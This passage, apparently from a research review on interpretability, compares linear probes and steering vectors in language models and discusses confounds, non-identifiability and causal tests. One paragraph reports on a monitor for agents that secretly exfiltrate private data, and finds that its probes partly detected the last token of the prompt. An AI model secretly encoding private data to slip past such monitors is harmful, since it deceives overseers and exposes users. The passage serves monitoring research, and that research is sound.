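where Jv is the change in the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures how strongly v affects the output in general, the second how much the concept's probability can change in this context, and the third whether v favours the right words.

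If the concept's words have a total probability P, the second factor is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.03 when P is 0.001. With the other factors equal, the same direction would have about a sixteenth of the effect at the lower probability. In tests with 50 concepts and four model families, a low first factor reduced the effect by 84 per cent and a low second factor by 95 per cent. Measuring a logit margin instead of a probability removes the second factor, so a direction that appears unused when measured by probability may still change the margin.

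Shafran and Geva also restricted probes to the directions that affect the output most. This improved median steering by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3 per cent. But the restriction also makes a probe more like an output-derived direction, and they measured steering by the probability of particular words, so the improvement is no evidence that the restricted probe represents the concept better.

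### The best direction for reading may be a poor one for steering

Even when the model uses a concept, the most accurate probe direction may differ from the direction that changes the concept. Suppose two classes differ by one unit in coordinate x and not at all in y. Within each class, x and y both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier is (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of y cancels variation in x unrelated to the class. The classifier separates the class means by 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 1 for the difference of means. But adding the classifier's weights to a hidden state also lowers y, which is irrelevant to the concept.

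Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction close to the classifier, and a large λ gives one close to the difference of means. Ridge regression on a two-way label produces the same family, so this experiment extends the comparison of Emneby and colleagues to concepts with two values.

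Stronger steering changes the model's other predictions more, which could make a direction look better than it is. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions' effects on the concept at strengths where each had the same small side effect, instead of at equal length. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on neutral sentences.

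For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models tested, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. Directions with equal side effects on neutral text may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

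Steering with a probe's weights may have a different effect from every output control just because the weights contain corrections such as the −0.9 above. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the hidden states removes these corrections. In the example, the within-class covariance turns (1, −0.9) into (0.19, 0), which has the same direction as the difference of means. Both directions are worth testing against the output controls.

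Choosing another direction does not always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of steering a model towards correct answers, including probe weights, a difference of means and three trained adapters. None consistently improved success on held-out questions. One adapter raised the reward during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a random direction. The tests were small, so they could have missed modest improvements.

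### Directions that follow the prompt

Output controls are built from answer tokens, so they can't detect a direction that follows something in the prompt. For example, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) built a direction from instructions to produce a large quantity, with no mention of risk. This direction changed the model's risk-taking more than the direction from an instruction to take risks. A contrast between bare numerals was almost unrelated to the risk direction, so the confound was the instruction to produce a large quantity, not the number tokens. An output control built from numerals would probably have failed to match, and a researcher could have taken that as evidence for a representation of risk.

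Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, found an even simpler confound while building a monitor for agents that secretly encode private data. They trained probes on the last prompt token to separate 20 malicious requests from 20 benign ones, all involving tools. The probes had an AUROC of 1.000 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, including the embedding layer. That layer comes before any attention, so a state there depends only on the current token and can't contain a judgement about the whole request.

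The malicious prompts ended in 13 different tokens and the benign ones in 5, with no overlap, so the last token was enough for the embedding probe to separate them. When Revankar and colleagues ended every prompt with the same sentence, that probe's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.500. Probes on later layers still averaged 0.999, or 0.977 when the benign prompts also contained the same block of credentials as the malicious ones, so their signal doesn't come only from the last token or the credentials. But the two groups still asked for different things, and the later-layer probes could be using other differences in wording from anywhere in the prompt.

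Negation can be a confound for truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a general direction, which separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, with one that separates them in affirmative statements but reverses them in negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10 per cent. The general direction became dominant in the middle layers. Fitting and testing a probe only on affirmative statements would not distinguish the two directions.

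A broader safeguard is to measure how much of a probe's accuracy the prompt alone explains. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a baseline classifier on features such as the year, domain, length and keywords of a question. It counts a hidden-state probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that the probe beats this baseline. If a model answers easy questions about older events correctly and questions about events after its training incorrectly, a probe can predict correctness just by detecting recent dates. The paper therefore adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong.

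### Different directions with the same effect

Suppose that a direction steers well, matches no output control and survives these checks on the prompt. It still may not be the only direction with that effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that output behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector. To first order, adding v changes the logits by Jv. If another vector v₀ lies in the null space of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0, then

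J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

The vectors v and v + v₀ point in different directions but have the same effect on the output. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v also gives the same effect, so infinitely many vectors have it.

In the late state of the four-number model, adding (0, 0, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0) or (−2, 0, 2, 0) has exactly the same effect on every answer under either answer code, because the last block ignores the first coordinate. The second vector shifts that coordinate towards "true" and the third shifts it towards "false". A researcher can't tell from behaviour alone which of the three vectors they have found.

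Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that researchers intervene at one layer, that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to reveal different values of the concept, and that steering can affect the output at all. They prove the result only for the linear approximation. The result also requires a null space, which they support with evidence that J often has a low effective rank. But a low effective rank usually means that some directions have very small effects, not zero.

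The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so a fixed v₀ has to lie in its null space for every prompt of interest, which may be hard to satisfy. Shafran and Geva found that the output depends mainly on about 23 to 47 directions in a typical context, but that these directions vary between contexts. A vector that has no effect on the output for one prompt may therefore affect it for another, so testing on varied prompts can rule out some alternatives.

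Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. They compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random orthogonal vector of length 1, for five traits in two models. The average difference was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their threshold of 0.2. But random directions have little effect in a large space, as earlier sections showed, so the similarity may mean only that a little noise doesn't change steering much. When they tested 50 orthogonal directions for each trait, the average differences for sentiment were 0.27 and 0.29, above their threshold.

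They also compared difference-of-means vectors with first principal components and found cosines between −0.54 and 0.32. The traits in the resulting text differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 produced similar scores. Vectors pointing in partly opposite directions should have produced different scores if either strongly controlled sentiment, so a simpler explanation is that both had little effect.

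The proof is still a good reason not to call a direction *the* representation of truth just because it steers well. But the proof covers only effects on the output. Two vectors with the same effect on the logits may affect the layers in between differently, so measuring those layers can distinguish them.

### When the hidden state and the answer disagree

In some experiments, a probe gives the right answer where the model's own answer is wrong, so it can't simply be reading the token the model is about to output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* examines prompts whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as prompts stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. It fits a probe on questions where the evidence and common sense agree, then applies it unchanged to 80 questions where they conflict. In eight models, the probe gave the answer supported by the evidence on at least 96.9 per cent of these questions,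 while the models' Yes or No answers were right on 35 to 53 per cent.

On the same intermediate states, the logit lens was right only 50 to 58 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't work by reading a Yes or No that the unembedding could already decode. It is weaker evidence about causal direction because, as the paper acknowledges, the label partly coincided with the format of the question. The paper therefore relies on stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. Qwen2.5-14B's probe and its own answers were both always right on these questions, which supports the claim that the hidden state contains the causal answer but doesn't reproduce the gap.

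The paper describes the wrong answers as a return to common sense. But a model that always followed common sense would score near zero on these questions, so scores near 50 per cent suggest that a model often ignores the direction of causation. Scores also depend heavily on the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26 per cent when asked for a Yes or No, but 99 per cent when choosing between two causal arrows labelled A and B.

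*Causal Tongue-Tie* also tests whether the model uses the direction. Changing a hidden state's component along the direction moved the accuracy of the Yes or No answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. Removing the direction reduced the divergence between the model's predictions for paired questions with opposite causal directions by 96 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for a random direction. The paper concludes that the model uses the direction to compare the questions. However, the direction comes from the differences between the hidden states of such pairs, so removing it should make the states more alike whatever it represents.

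At layer 27 of a 28-layer model, copying the whole hidden state from a matching common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. By that layer, the copied state probably already contained the answer token the model was about to output. This result shows that the late state can change the answer, but not that the causal direction does.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* replaces the model's MLPs with sparse features, and its ablations also separate content from output. The clearest case is toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, where ablating the features that fed only the probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any next token.

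Ablating the output-only features predictably changed every token, since the method chose them for their contribution to the token. It is more informative that the toxicity score can fall so far without affecting the next word. When a model continues a quoted insult with a neutral word such as "removed", the insult's toxicity may not matter for that word. It could still influence later text, which the experiment did not measure.

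The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma, ablating the probe-only features lowered the score by 12.1, from 41.9 to 29.8, and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Ablating the features that fed both the probe and the logit lowered the score by 38.9 and changed 67 per cent of the tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged. So even within one study, whether a probe and the output rely on different features depends on the concept and the model.

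### What positive evidence looks like

Evidence for a latent representation has to show that the direction carries the concept in different settings and that later computation uses it. It is a start if the direction still follows the label after relabelling, but it should also work with other tasks and wordings. Transfer was only partial in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. Probes fitted on one wording averaged only 67 per cent accuracy on other wordings. On a second dataset of causal questions, the original probe reached 84 to 91 per cent at layer 24 but only 51 to 61 per cent at layer 16. These tests measure whether the concept can be read from the direction, so a study that claims the model uses the direction should also test whether its steering effect transfers.

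Researchers can distinguish a concept from a planned answer before the model writes anything by checking how steering affects intermediate computation. In the four-number model, the early direction's effect on the planned token reverses when the answer code is switched, while a direction that only promotes A would raise the plan for A under either code. In a real model, the researcher could fit a separate probe for a quantity that later layers compute from the concept and check whether steering changes that quantity as predicted. The residual stream also carries the added vector forward unchanged, so the researcher should subtract that vector before reading the later state. Otherwise, the second probe may only be detecting the vector.

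In the strongest intervention tests, such as Dalton's carry test, the predicted output differs for each input. A carry from the previous column should turn a 4 in the answer into a 5, but a 7 into an 8, so an intervention that always promotes the same digit would fail. Dalton also chose problems where changing the carry should leave every other digit alone. Training a carry subspace with a version of DAS produced the complete predicted answer for 1.6 per cent of 64 problems in one training stage and 12.5 per cent in the other. Copying activations between problems never produced it. The spider-to-ant swap in the previous section is a successful test of the same kind.

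Predicted values are less informative if they correspond one-to-one with the output. In the hidden-state process of Emneby and colleagues, each belief implies exactly one distribution over the next symbol, and the probes read the state just before the unembedding. A direction that changes the prediction correctly could therefore represent either the belief or the prediction.

Their birth-year experiment is better in this respect because they intervened at the last token of the person's name, before the model had read the words "was born in 19". The hidden state could not yet contain a plan to answer that question. The ridge direction still moved the later prediction towards the right decade, although it only halved the intervention loss. It also had a cosine of 0.90 with the DAS direction, which Emneby and colleagues had trained on the digit scores. So a direction can closely match an output-trained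 one even when a simple plan to write a digit is unlikely to explain the match.

Another test would be to ask whether the person was old enough to vote in 1950. Shifting the model's representation of the birth year from the 1920s to the 1980s should change the answer from yes to no, whichever tokens stand for yes and no. There would be no reason to expect this change if the direction only made a different decade digit more likely in the output.
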